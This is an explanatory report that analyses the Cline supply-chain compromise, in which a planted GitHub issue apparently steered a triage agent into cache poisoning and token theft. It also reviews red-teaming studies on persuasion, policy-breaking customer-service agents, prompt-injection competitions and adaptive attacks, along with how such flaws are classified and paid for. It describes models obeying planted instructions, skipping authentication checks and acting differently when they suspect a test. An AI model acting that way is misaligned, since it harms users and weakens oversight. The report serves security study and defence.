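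Someone had to persuade the model to do this, which was hardly necessary at Instagram. But the developers had let an agent that sorts bug reports run arbitrary commands, even though it did not need that ability. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concedes that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", or the ability to run commands.

### From a bug report to the release process

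The developers had limited the agent in other ways. It could read the code and write on issues, but it could not change the code and had no credentials for publishing releases. A separate job had those credentials and used them to publish a test version of Cline every night.

The two jobs shared a cache, which stores downloaded software components so that jobs don't have to fetch them again. Willison (2026) points out that both jobs looked for their components under the same name, so the nightly release job would load whatever was stored there. GitHub does not let a job overwrite a stored component, but it deletes old ones when the cache gets too full. An attacker who controlled the first job could therefore fill the cache with junk until the original components were deleted, then store tampered ones under the same name. That night, the release job would run the attacker's code with access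 to the publishing credentials.

Those credentials also worked for regular releases. Two of the marketplaces for Cline's extension tie credentials to a publisher rather than to a single product. On npm, the registry developers use to install the command-line program, the nightly and regular versions belonged to the same package.

Only the first step of the attack depended on the model. Separate caches would have kept the attacker away from the release job, and separate credentials would have limited the damage from a theft to the test versions. The agent probably looked harmless because its short list of permissions did not include the cache.

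### Unanswered reports and a credential that stayed valid

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline's developers add the sorting agent |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| January 8 to February 7 | Khan tries a developer, the chief executive and the security address again |
| January 28 | Another GitHub account opens an issue with planted instructions in Cline's real project |
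| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
| February 10 | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they have working credentials for Cline |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes the tampered version, 2.3.0, on npm |
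| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| February 17, 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks version 2.3.0 as deprecated |

In the 39 days before he published, Khan received only a ticket number. Cline later told him its response time had been "unacceptable". A fix in the first three weeks would have come before the January 28 issue.

Khan's tests probably inspired that issue, which appeared 12 days before his article. He had run them on a public copy of Cline, where anyone could read his trial issues. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, a digest of an article in The Register, quotes a later statement in which Khan said that a different person had found the method in that copy and used it against Cline.

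After the disclosure, Cline replaced the credentials for the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, another marketplace for editor extensions. For npm, the developers deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens and saw none, but that page did not list the exposed token. When Khan forwarded the anonymous sender's claim, Cline again assured him that every old token was invalid. Testing the old token would have shown that it still worked.

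*Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026), written for the security company Endor Labs, found that Cline had already set up a safer way to publish on npm, using short-lived credentials tied to its automated jobs. However, Cline apparently still allowed publishing with a long-lived token, so the attacker could bypass the safer method. Cline has since disabled the old method.

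### How strong the link is

Cline's incident report explains how an attacker could have stolen the token through the sorting agent, but does not state that this attacker did. Most of the evidence comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury investigated with the help of an AI tool.

Bargury recovered the deleted January 28 issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. The account that opened it had a name imitating GitHub's automation and had copied Cline's project 12 minutes earlier. The issue's title closely followed Khan's tests and pointed the agent to a package that would download and run another script. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". Bargury could not recover the script, so its exact effect is unknown.

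The nightly job began to fail three days later. Khan recognised a sign of Cacheract, a tool he had published for demonstrating attacks on GitHub's cache. The failures suggest that somebody had tampered with the cache, but they do not prove that the theft worked. The anonymous email is stronger evidence, because its sender claimed to have valid npm and Open VSX credentials, and the claim about npm turned out to be true a week later.

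There is no public record of the agent's run on January 28 or of the token leaving GitHub. Someone could have stolen the token another way, for example from a developer's computer, but they would have had to take the same credential that this flaw exposed, in the same few weeks. Prompt injection was therefore very probably the first step. It is less certain that the person who opened the issue also published the release, because whoever stole the token could have passed it on.

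Some accounts claim more than this evidence supports. The Hacker News (2026) describes the full chain of attack and writes that "this is exactly what happened". Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, but Cline had removed the agent by then, and the attacker could only have used a credential stolen earlier.

Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security firm grith.ai, which called the case "the supply chain equivalent of confused deputy" because developers had trusted Cline and got OpenClaw as well. The comparison fits the earlier steps better than the release itself, because the sorting agent and the nightly job both used their access on behalf of a stranger. On February 17 the attacker already had the token, and npm accepted the release because the token was valid.

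### A second agent on users' machines

The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), confirms that the attacker changed only the package's configuration file, adding a command that installed the latest version of OpenClaw whenever someone installed Cline. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and can manage email, run programs and browse the web. The Cline program was identical to the previous version, and the extensions for code editors were unaffected.

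Version 2.3.0 was the current release for almost exactly eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in that time. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared because it came from a user account rather than Cline's automated jobs.

The figure is plausible, since Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to February 17, or about 4,650 per eight hours. But one machine can download a package several times, and automated build systems routinely do. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a grith.ai headline that LWN (2026) repeated, treats every download as a separate developer's machine. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News.

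Security companies disagreed about the danger. Likhith warned that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service with wide access to the computer, which could give an attacker a lasting foothold. Plate found that the tampered release neither installed nor started this service, and thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". Sarah Gooding of the security company Socket found that "nothing ran automatically beyond the install", quoted in CSO Online's *Compromised npm package silently installs OpenClaw on developer machines* (2026). A reader on LWN added that OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects it to a language model. Likhith also mentioned a serious flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected only versions older than the one the release installed.

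The milder assessment is better supported, and the advisory rates the severity as low. OSV's database entry *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) nevertheless records the release as malicious code. OpenClaw did little on these machines, but nobody had agreed to install it, so both labels are defensible.

The attacker could have used the same command to install a program that stole passwords and source code. Until February 9, the exposed credentials also covered Cline's editor extension, which had more than five million installs and could update itself automatically. Cline checked the extension releases from that period against its own records and found that it had authorised all of them. Replacing those credentials in time protected the extension's users afterwards, but users of the command-line program avoided worse harm only because the attacker chose not to cause it.

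The motive is unknown. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, partly because the same account had probed a test project of the software company New Relic a day earlier. But a demonstration would not have required installing unwanted software on strangers' computers.

Those users had no part in the decision to let an AI agent read bug reports, and most had probably never heard of it. Being careful with AI agents would not have helped them, because the tampered version arrived as an ordinary update to a program they trusted.

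### Agents in other build systems

Many other projects use similar agents. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of GitHub that found about 30,300 job files mentioning the Anthropic tool Cline had used. The search does not show how many of these jobs strangers can trigger.

The researchers tested 11 attacks on agents from four providers, including Cline, by running real jobs in temporary projects. Every provider had at least one serious weakness. The best of three simulators predicted only four of the 14 attack routes that worked on GitHub, because simulators lack features such as the credentials that GitHub leaves in a job's files.

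Newer models mostly ignored instructions planted in issues and proposed code changes. Three Claude models, including two of the same generation as the one Khan had tested, resisted all four such attacks. This is limited reassurance, because the researchers ran each attack only five times, and five failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 43%. Khan had also used different wording, which worked every time.

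Planting instructions in a project file was more reliable. Coding agents often read a file containing the owner's standing instructions, and a stranger who proposes a change can include their own version of it. The job may load this version before the agent reviews the change. Seven of the nine models followed the planted instructions in both attacks of this kind, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. In one test, the file included a note to the agent that another team would check certain security code. Claude reported a flaw in that code when the file was absent but not when it was present.

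An owner could have written the same instruction for good reasons, so little about it suggested an attack. The surrounding software had presented a stranger's file to the model as the owner's, much as Copilot's search page had presented the text of a link as the user's request.

Without defences, all nine attacks in these tests on agents that reviewed proposed changes succeeded. Removing stored credentials, taking away unneeded tools and deleting instruction files before the review together reduced this to two, but also prevented the agent from completing one of five legitimate tasks. Refusing to run the agent for anyone outside a trusted list stopped all nine attacks, but an open-source project may want an agent to handle the many reports and changes it receives from strangers. Cline gave up its sorting agent and promised that any future automation would have read-only access and no ability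 to run commands.

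## Experiments on talking AI agents out of their rules

Khan's trials on the Cline agent were small, and so were the GitInject experiments. Larger experiments give a better idea of how often models break their rules and what an attacker has to do to make them. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. These two ways of counting can give very different figures for the same model.

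### Persuasion techniques from psychology

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether techniques that influence people also work on a language model. They used seven principles described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, such as deference to authority and the wish to stay consistent with an earlier commitment. For each principle, they wrote a request that used it and a similar one that didn't. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug, both of which it was supposed to refuse. In 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33% of the plain requests and 72% of the persuasive ones.

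Some of the changes in wording were tiny. When the user cited the support of a famous AI developer instead of someone with no knowledge of AI, compliance with the request for an insult rose from 32% to 72%. When the user first asked for a milder insult, the model then gave the stronger one every time. These results are weak evidence about dangerous requests, because an insult that the user has asked for harms nobody.

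In May 2026, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues published a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which can all reason in text before they answer. This time every request was for help with making a regulated substance. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination of three models, six substances, seven persuasion principles and two versions of the request, 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. It had some effect in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the effect was statistically significant in 19.

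Commitment again worked best. Compliance rose from 47% to 83% when the model had already answered an easier question of the same kind. Flattery and similar appeals to liking raised compliance only from 19% to 26%, and a model's reasoning sometimes included the remark that "the user is trying to butter me up". The researchers warn against ranking the principles by these figures, because the effects depended heavily on the wording.

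The researchers used a pilot to pick substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, since persuasion can't show an effect if the answer never changes. The 35% for plain requests is therefore not the share of all drug recipes that these models would give out. The increase of 16 percentage points is the useful result, and it applies to requests near the boundary of what a model will do.

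The increase in the first study was 39 points. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, presented the smaller effect as good news about newer models. Those models may well be harder to persuade, but the researchers had also changed the requests and the wording, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models. Running the old prompts on the new models would show this.

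These models had no tools and no customer accounts to protect. The experiments show that a user with no technical skill can change what a model writes through ordinary social pressure, but not how often such pressure would get an agent to take a forbidden action.

### Customer service agents with a policy

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) simulated an airline and a shop whose agents could look up and change customers' records. Each agent had a written policy that covered, for example, which tickets a customer could cancel. The researchers adapted 50 scenarios from an existing test, 20 for the airline and 30 for the shop, so that the customer always wanted something the policy did not allow.

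The customer was also an AI, a system of several language models called CRAFT. One part picked out the policy rules relevant to the request. Another invented a false premise, such as that the customer had bought insurance, and a third listed true facts that the customer should withhold. The last part held the conversation, for up to 30 turns. CRAFT tried each scenario four times.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both attacker and airline agent, CRAFT got the agent to break its policy in 70% of conversations. A simulated customer who had no strategy and just asked for the forbidden action succeeded in 42.5%. A well-known jailbreak that tells the model it has no restrictions succeeded in 35%. Nakash and colleagues found that an agent usually kept refusing once it had recognised bad intent, which may explain why such an obvious attack did worse than simply asking.

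The researchers removed parts of CRAFT to see which ones mattered. Without the invented premise, the success rate fell from 70% to about 47%. Without the list of facts to avoid, it fell only to 67.5%, a difference of two conversations out of 80. The invented premise mattered far more in these results than leaving out awkward facts, although Nakash and colleagues describe leaving them out as important. An airline could check a customer's claim about insurance against the booking.

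The shop scenarios are closer to the Instagram takeovers. The researchers added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, and gave it a tool for doing so. GPT-4o never skipped the check for a customer who simply asked, but skipped it in 2.5% of conversations with CRAFT. The Chinese model Qwen2.5 skipped it in 18% of conversations with a customer who simply asked and 32% with CRAFT. The agent could go ahead without authentication because the rule existed only in the model's instructions.

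Nakash and colleagues also tried three simple defences. Telling the model that the policy outranked the user's wishes helped little. Repeating the relevant rules before each of the agent's answers worked best, and lowered the success rate of a single attempt. But given four attempts, CRAFT still succeeded in more than 80% of scenarios. CRAFT had access to the agent's full policy, which a real customer might not have.

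### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

Human attackers are more inventive than a fixed program. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The UK AI Security Institute was a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents based on 22 models in 44 invented scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, the participant had to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

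Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded. The organisers also give a success rate of 12.7% per session, in which a participant could make many attempts. The per-session rate is needed to estimate how often a determined visitor gets through, while the per-attempt rate is better for estimating the effect of one message.

Participants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid their attack in content that the agent would read, as the attackers of Copilot and Cline did, compared with 5.7% when they typed it into the chat. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where hidden attacks succeeded in 36.8% of sessions and typed ones in 4.2%. Every model failed repeatedly and for every kind of violation the organisers had asked for. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

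Many of the successful attacks imitated a trusted part of the model's context, such as the operator's system prompt or the model's own reasoning. In others, the attacker pretended that a new session had begun. This fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

The organisers collected 4,700 successful attacks into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, and ran it on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after a single attempt, and most did so in nearly all scenarios when given ten attempts at each. These rates are high because the organisers chose attacks already known to work, but real attackers do that too. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models usually worked on weaker ones as well. One template, which could be reused by replacing only the harmful request, succeeded against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of scenarios.

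### Defences against attackers who adapt

A fixed collection of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested with old attacks or weak automated ones that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

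Nasr and colleagues used attackers, which can be programs or people, that change their attack after seeing the result of each attempt. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of these attacks succeeded. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 human participants, who beat the defences in every scenario they attacked.

The attackers had plenty of computing power, and for some attacks they could inspect the model's internals, which a stranger in a support chat cannot do. The study tested whether a defence could be broken but did not measure how difficult this would be for a criminal. A defence that failed in these tests may still stop casual attackers.

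### Attack rates in recent system cards

AI developers publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's cards have the most detailed figures on prompt injection. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of web-browsing agents, an attacker that adapted to the model's behaviour succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against one Claude model before extra safeguards took effect. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder reported a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. The two rates are comparable only if the extra safeguards were off in both tests. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use, a true rate of about 2% could still produce zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios.

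Comparisons are easier on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection that Gray Swan developed with Anthropic and government institutes in the UK and US. The Japanese site TechFeed describes it as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with one attempt and 5.5% with 15. The rates for Opus 5 were 0.2% and 2.0%. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are one model with different safeguards, had rates of 2.6% and 2.8% with 15 attempts, so a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point may mean little.

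Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as the company's most robust yet on this benchmark, but also says that it accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A model can thus get better at ignoring instructions hidden in a web page while getting worse at doubting a user who falsely claims to have permission. That weakness matters more in a support chat, because attackers can message the model directly.

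The trend is less clear for OpenAI's models. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-thinking a robustness score of 0.998 against known attacks and the later GPT-5.5 only 0.963, which means the share of successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. In August 2026 OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6, described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The largest version, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses, and on 3.77% of tests with instructions hidden in emails, web pages or files.

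Google has published less. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that training Gemini on realistic attacks had significantly lowered the attacks' success rate. But according to VentureBeat, neither Google nor Meta gives a figure for prompt injection in its system cards. Outsiders therefore cannot look up how Meta's models compare with Claude or GPT, although Meta offers an agent to millions of people.

| Test | Results | Fair comparison |
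|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's injection benchmark, 15 attempts (TechFeed) | Opus 4.8: 5.5%; Opus 5: 2.0% | Any model on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts |
| Anthropic's browser test (The Decoder) | Opus 5: 0% across 129 scenarios | Other Claude models with the same safeguards |
| OpenAI's robustness score (VentureBeat) | GPT-5.4-thinking: 0.998; GPT-5.5: 0.963 | These two models with each other |
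| OpenAI's indirect attacks (TechRepublic) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77%; Terra: 3.32%; Luna: 2.94% | The three versions of GPT-5.6 |

Claude models have clearly become more resistant to known forms of indirect injection. TechFeed also reports that Gray Swan replaced its benchmark from the 2025 competition because Claude models had nearly reached a perfect score on it. A year earlier, the attacks in that benchmark had worked on almost every model within ten attempts. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar attacks, and the work of Nasr and colleagues gives reason to expect that newly invented attacks will succeed more often. The drop from the competition's 27.1% to 0.2% doesn't measure progress, because the 27.1% counts sessions with people who kept trying and the 0.2% counts single attempts from a fixed list.

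### What repeated attempts add up to

A low success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and no attempt affects another, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.2% per attempt, the figure for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the same calculation gives 18%.

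Real attempts, however, are rarely independent. In the IBM experiment, CRAFT succeeded against GPT-4o's airline agent in 70% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of four should have succeeded in 99% of scenarios, but the actual figure was 85%. All four attempts failed in three of the 20 scenarios, while in others the attack succeeded easily. For Qwen2.5 in the shop scenarios, the formula predicts 78%, but the actual figure was 47%.

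In an extreme case, an attack always works on 1% of a company's accounts and never works on the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries it 100 times on one account still has only a 1% chance of getting in, while one who tries it once on each of 100 accounts can expect to get into one of them.

An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and so will one who builds up to a request within a conversation, as the commitment experiments showed. VentureBeat cites a test by the security company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% over several turns. Once an attacker has found a wording that works reliably, the earlier average success rate no longer applies.

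A rate limit lowers an attacker's chance of success by capping the number of attempts in a given period. If a company allows five attempts per account per day, an attacker with a 1% chance on each attempt has a 4.9% chance of getting into a particular account that day. Making 100 attempts would take 20 days, which gives the company time to notice and block the attacker.

This protects a specific victim much better than it protects the customers as a group. A thief who would accept any of 1,000 valuable usernames could make five attempts on each and expect to get into about 49 accounts in a day. To prevent that, the company would also have to limit how many accounts one person can try. Attackers can make this difficult by using a VPN or many false identities. A limit on chat messages also doesn't protect against text planted in emails.

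### From the laboratory to real incidents

The patients, tickets and customer accounts in these experiments were invented, and the participants had permission to attack them. Participants got quick feedback and could be paid for succeeding, but risked nothing if they failed. A criminal may face a blocked account or arrest, which should discourage some attempts, but may also have months to prepare and a far larger reward than a share of the prize money. The success rates in these experiments could therefore be too high or too low for a given product.

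Many of the models tested are also old by now. IBM's agents used models such as GPT-4o, and the competition took place in early 2025, so the exact rates should not be applied to the models of late 2026. The results are still relevant because a company may keep an older or cheaper model in its support chat long after better ones have appeared.

Newer models pose a different problem because they recognise tests more often. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of the audit conversations the company examined, compared with 32% for Opus 5. These audits covered general behaviour rather than prompt injection, but if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a low attack success rate in tests may understate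 the risk. OpenAI similarly warns about its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

The experiments' main limitation is that they reveal little about the software around a model. They usually count an attack as successful when the model produces a forbidden answer or tool call. In a real product, the executor might block that call, in which case an easily persuaded model would do little harm. Conversely, AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow and NebuSec's on Muse could have worked even against a model with a perfect score on every test described here.

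The Instagram takeovers most resemble the conversations in IBM's experiment in which the customer used no strategy, though it remains disputed whether anyone tricked Meta's chatbot. GPT-4o authenticated these customers in every conversation, while Qwen2.5 often did not. Both models had an explicit rule to authenticate customers, which Meta's assistant may not have had.

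## How such incidents are classified

Meta attributed the Instagram takeovers to a bug in account recovery, the attorney general of Maine considered them a data breach, and many reporters wrote about a tricked chatbot. Such labels can differ because people need them for different purposes. Engineers want to know the type of flaw and its severity. A company that receives a report also has to decide whether it describes a security flaw at all, which affects whether the finder gets paid. Lawyers ask whether the company must notify regulators or customers.

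Answering one of these questions often does not settle the others. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, had a critical severity score but no known victims. An employee who sends a customer list to the wrong address may cause a reportable breach even if the software has no flaw.

### What the catalogues record

The CVE Program gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read data, change it or stop people from using it.

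CWE is a catalogue of types of flaw, run by the American non-profit MITRE. CVSS is a formula that turns a flaw's characteristics into a severity score from 0 to 10. A record for one flaw can have a CVE number, a CWE type and a CVSS score.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of the ten main risks in a field. Its 2025 list for language model applications includes prompt injection, system prompt leakage and excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. In December 2025, it published a similar list for agents, which includes tool misuse and identity and privilege abuse. The entries overlap, so one incident can fall under several of them.

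MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes the steps attackers take against AI systems. One technique it lists is indirect prompt injection. Attackers used it against both Copilot and Cline, although the software around the two models failed in different ways.

The entries for AI are recent. According to the revision history in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, MITRE prepared the entry for prompt injection in 2024 and was still changing its links to other entries in April 2026.

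### The type of flaw at Instagram

The closest CWE entry for the Instagram takeovers is CWE-640. MITRE's *Weak Password Recovery Mechanism for Forgotten Password* defines it as a way to recover or change a password without knowing the old one, "but the mechanism is weak". According to the notes that GCVE reproduces, people often misuse this entry for any problem with changing passwords. The notes limit it to the recovery of forgotten passwords, which is what Meta built its tool for.

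Two other candidates concern authorisation. CWE-862 applies when software makes no authorisation check, and CWE-863 when it makes one incorrectly. Meta wrote to Nebraska that the system "did not properly verify" that the two email addresses matched, which could mean the check was either missing or faulty. In the same letter, Meta promised to repair the "authentication check". That term is also defensible, because sending a link to a registered mailbox is a way of checking who someone is. CWE-640 fits whether the missing step was authentication or authorisation.

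OWASP's entry on excessive agency partly fits the Meta incident. OWASP advises developers to have the software behind a model check authorisation rather than rely on the model's judgement, and Meta's software failed to do this. But the ability to start a password reset was not excessive in itself, because a recovery assistant needs it. The ability to link a new email address, which the attackers' videos show, is easier to criticise. The closest entry in OWASP's list for agents is identity and privilege abuse.

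Prompt injection is a poor classification for the incident if Meta's account is right. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines this weakness, CWE-1427, as a model's failure to distinguish the user's input from the developer's directives. The attacker in the published video wrote nothing that resembled a directive. According to Meta, the assistant passed on the request as its developers intended, so a model that separated input from directives perfectly would have done the same.

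OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly, as any input that changes a model's behaviour in an unintended way. The takeovers could qualify if Meta had instructed the assistant to demand proof of ownership and the attackers' messages led it to skip that step. Meta has not published the assistant's instructions.

Another of MITRE's CWE entries for AI, CWE-1426, fits better. It covers products that do not sufficiently check a generative model's output against their security policy. At Instagram, the assistant apparently passed on an email address, and other software acted on it without comparing it with Meta's records. Even this label overstates the model's role, since an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have had the same flaw.

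### Flaws in hosted services

Meta does not appear to have published a CVE for the Instagram flaw, and its letter to Nebraska does not mention one. CVE identifiers traditionally helped customers find out which software to update. Instagram's users had nothing to install, because the faulty code ran on Meta's servers.

The CVE rules nevertheless allow identifiers for such flaws. An organisation that assigns them must not refuse one solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. If every affected product exists only as a hosted service, the record gets a special tag. The rules recommend but do not require an identifier when a flaw could cause significant harm, even if nobody outside the company has to act. Meta would therefore not have broken a strict duty by leaving the flaw without one.

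The supplier normally gets the first chance to assign a CVE identifier. If a flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the CVE programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists. So an outsider could still request an identifier for the Instagram flaw.

Other companies already publish such records. Microsoft did so for EchoLeak, although it had fixed the flaw on its own servers. SecurityWeek reported that Google Cloud also decided to assign CVE identifiers to critical flaws that need no action by customers. Counts of CVEs are a poor way to compare companies because a company that discloses flaws in its hosted assistants can look less secure than one that fixes them silently.

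Counting the flaws in a single attack can also be difficult. Under the CVE rules, problems that a developer can fix independently should get separate identifiers, while conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination should share one. NebuSec's attack on Muse combined three independently fixable problems, so it could qualify for three identifiers.

In August 2026, the CVE Program clarified that getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. Scanning emails for prompt injection is one such technique, since it will always miss some attacks. Fooling the scanner would not be enough for a CVE, but using text planted in an email to steal an employee's data could be. The rule makes an exception for specific mistakes in a protection, which could include Copilot's failure to recognise one common way of writing a link.

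Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook with more detailed guidance on when flaws in AI systems should get identifiers. According to the draft, most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

### A severity score for the Instagram flaw

No official CVSS score for the Instagram flaw is known, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It uses version 3.1 of the formula, which is still common although version 4.0 came out in 2023.

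The formula first measures the impact. Suppose the attacker can read everything in the account, change everything and lock out the owner. Confidentiality, integrity and availability then all have a high impact, for which the formula uses the value 0.56:

- 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148
- Impact: 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873

The other half measures how easy the attack is. The attacker works over the internet (0.85), the attack has low complexity (0.77), and it requires no existing privileges (0.85) and no action by the victim (0.85):

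- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Total: 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760

CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, which gives a score of 9.8, rated critical. If the attack has high complexity, 0.44 replaces 0.77, which lowers exploitability to 2.221 and the total to 8.094. The score is then 8.1, which is rated high.

Low is the better choice for attack complexity. High complexity means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and the need for a VPN does not qualify because an attacker can switch one on. Two-factor authentication did apparently stop the attack, but under CVSS 3.1, users should assume a vulnerable configuration when they score a flaw.

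The impact is more debatable. A thief gained full control of one account, but that account holds only a tiny part of Instagram's data. Someone who scores the effect on the whole service might rate the impact low in all three categories. With low complexity, this gives a score of 7.3.

CVSS measures what a flaw makes possible, so the score would be 9.8 whether attackers took over one account or 20,225. Meta's internal SEV levels rate incidents, so a CVSS score and a SEV level for the same event can be far apart without either being wrong. Meta first rated the September Muse flaw SEV-2, the middle of a five-point scale and a level it typically uses for incidents with significant impact, according to Reuters.

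Small choices also explain why Microsoft scored the Copilot flaw SearchLeak 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The formula gives a flaw that only exposes confidential data a 6.5 if the victim has to do something and a 7.5 if not. In SearchLeak, the victim had to click a link, which supports Microsoft's lower score.

EchoLeak again has a score of 7.5 in the same database, but Microsoft gave it 9.3. The higher score applies if the flaw also lets an attacker change some data and affects systems beyond the vulnerable part, and experts who agree on how an attack works can still disagree about how far its effects extend.

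None of these scores measures how often a model follows an attacker's instructions. An injection that works in one of 200 attempts can get the same score as one that works every time, unless the scorer treats the model's unpredictability as high complexity. A high-complexity rating would be reasonable for a single attempt, but less so if an attacker can easily send thousands of emails.

### What companies pay researchers for

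A bug bounty programme has to define a security flaw precisely enough to decide who gets paid. Meta's rules for Muse classify flaws mainly by the harm an attacker could do. The highest category is "compromise of Meta production and users beyond Muse", which includes a virtual machine escape and pays the programme's maximum of $300,000, as Koebler reported.

Meta's *Payout guidelines*, a general list for the company's products, offers up to $130,000 for taking over a Facebook or Instagram account. Sheasha gives the same maximum for a prompt injection affecting one Muse user. The two amounts are consistent, since someone who controls a person's agent may be able to do as much damage as someone who controls the person's account. Entries that appear to concern AI products list up to $130,000 for access to private user content but only $5,000 for "prompt smuggling", which suggests that Meta pays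 much more for the effect of an attack than for the technique.

Under these rules, a researcher who privately reported the Instagram flaw could have expected a large reward. But Meta also asks people to report "spam or social engineering techniques" through other channels. A report about manipulating a chatbot through conversation could end up there, but one that demonstrates an account takeover clearly belongs in the bug bounty programme.

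The missing authorisation check in the earlier Meta AI chatbot was easier to classify. Meta paid $10,000 for the report of the flaw, according to the researcher's account, which AppSecure published.

Google opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It paid most for "rogue actions", in which an attacker gets an assistant to change a victim's account or data. The standard reward for these was up to $20,000 in Google's main products. The programme excluded jailbreaks and objectionable answers, which Google asked users to report through the products themselves.

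Microsoft normally pays for reports of prompt injection only if the attack has "a security impact on users other than the attacker". EchoLeak would meet this test, because the attacker's email exposed an employee's data. Microsoft's rules also exclude attempts to extract the system prompt and cases in which a model only simulates running a program. Microsoft accepts reports of offensive or inaccurate Copilot answers separately, as "AI derived harm".

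OpenAI classifies some of the same attacks differently. In March 2026 it started a safety bug bounty for serious risks that may not "meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". These include third-party text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent. A flaw like EchoLeak could therefore count as a security vulnerability at Microsoft and a safety issue at OpenAI. The researcher may get paid in either case, and OpenAI can move reports between its safety and security programmes.

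### Jailbreaks and extracted prompts

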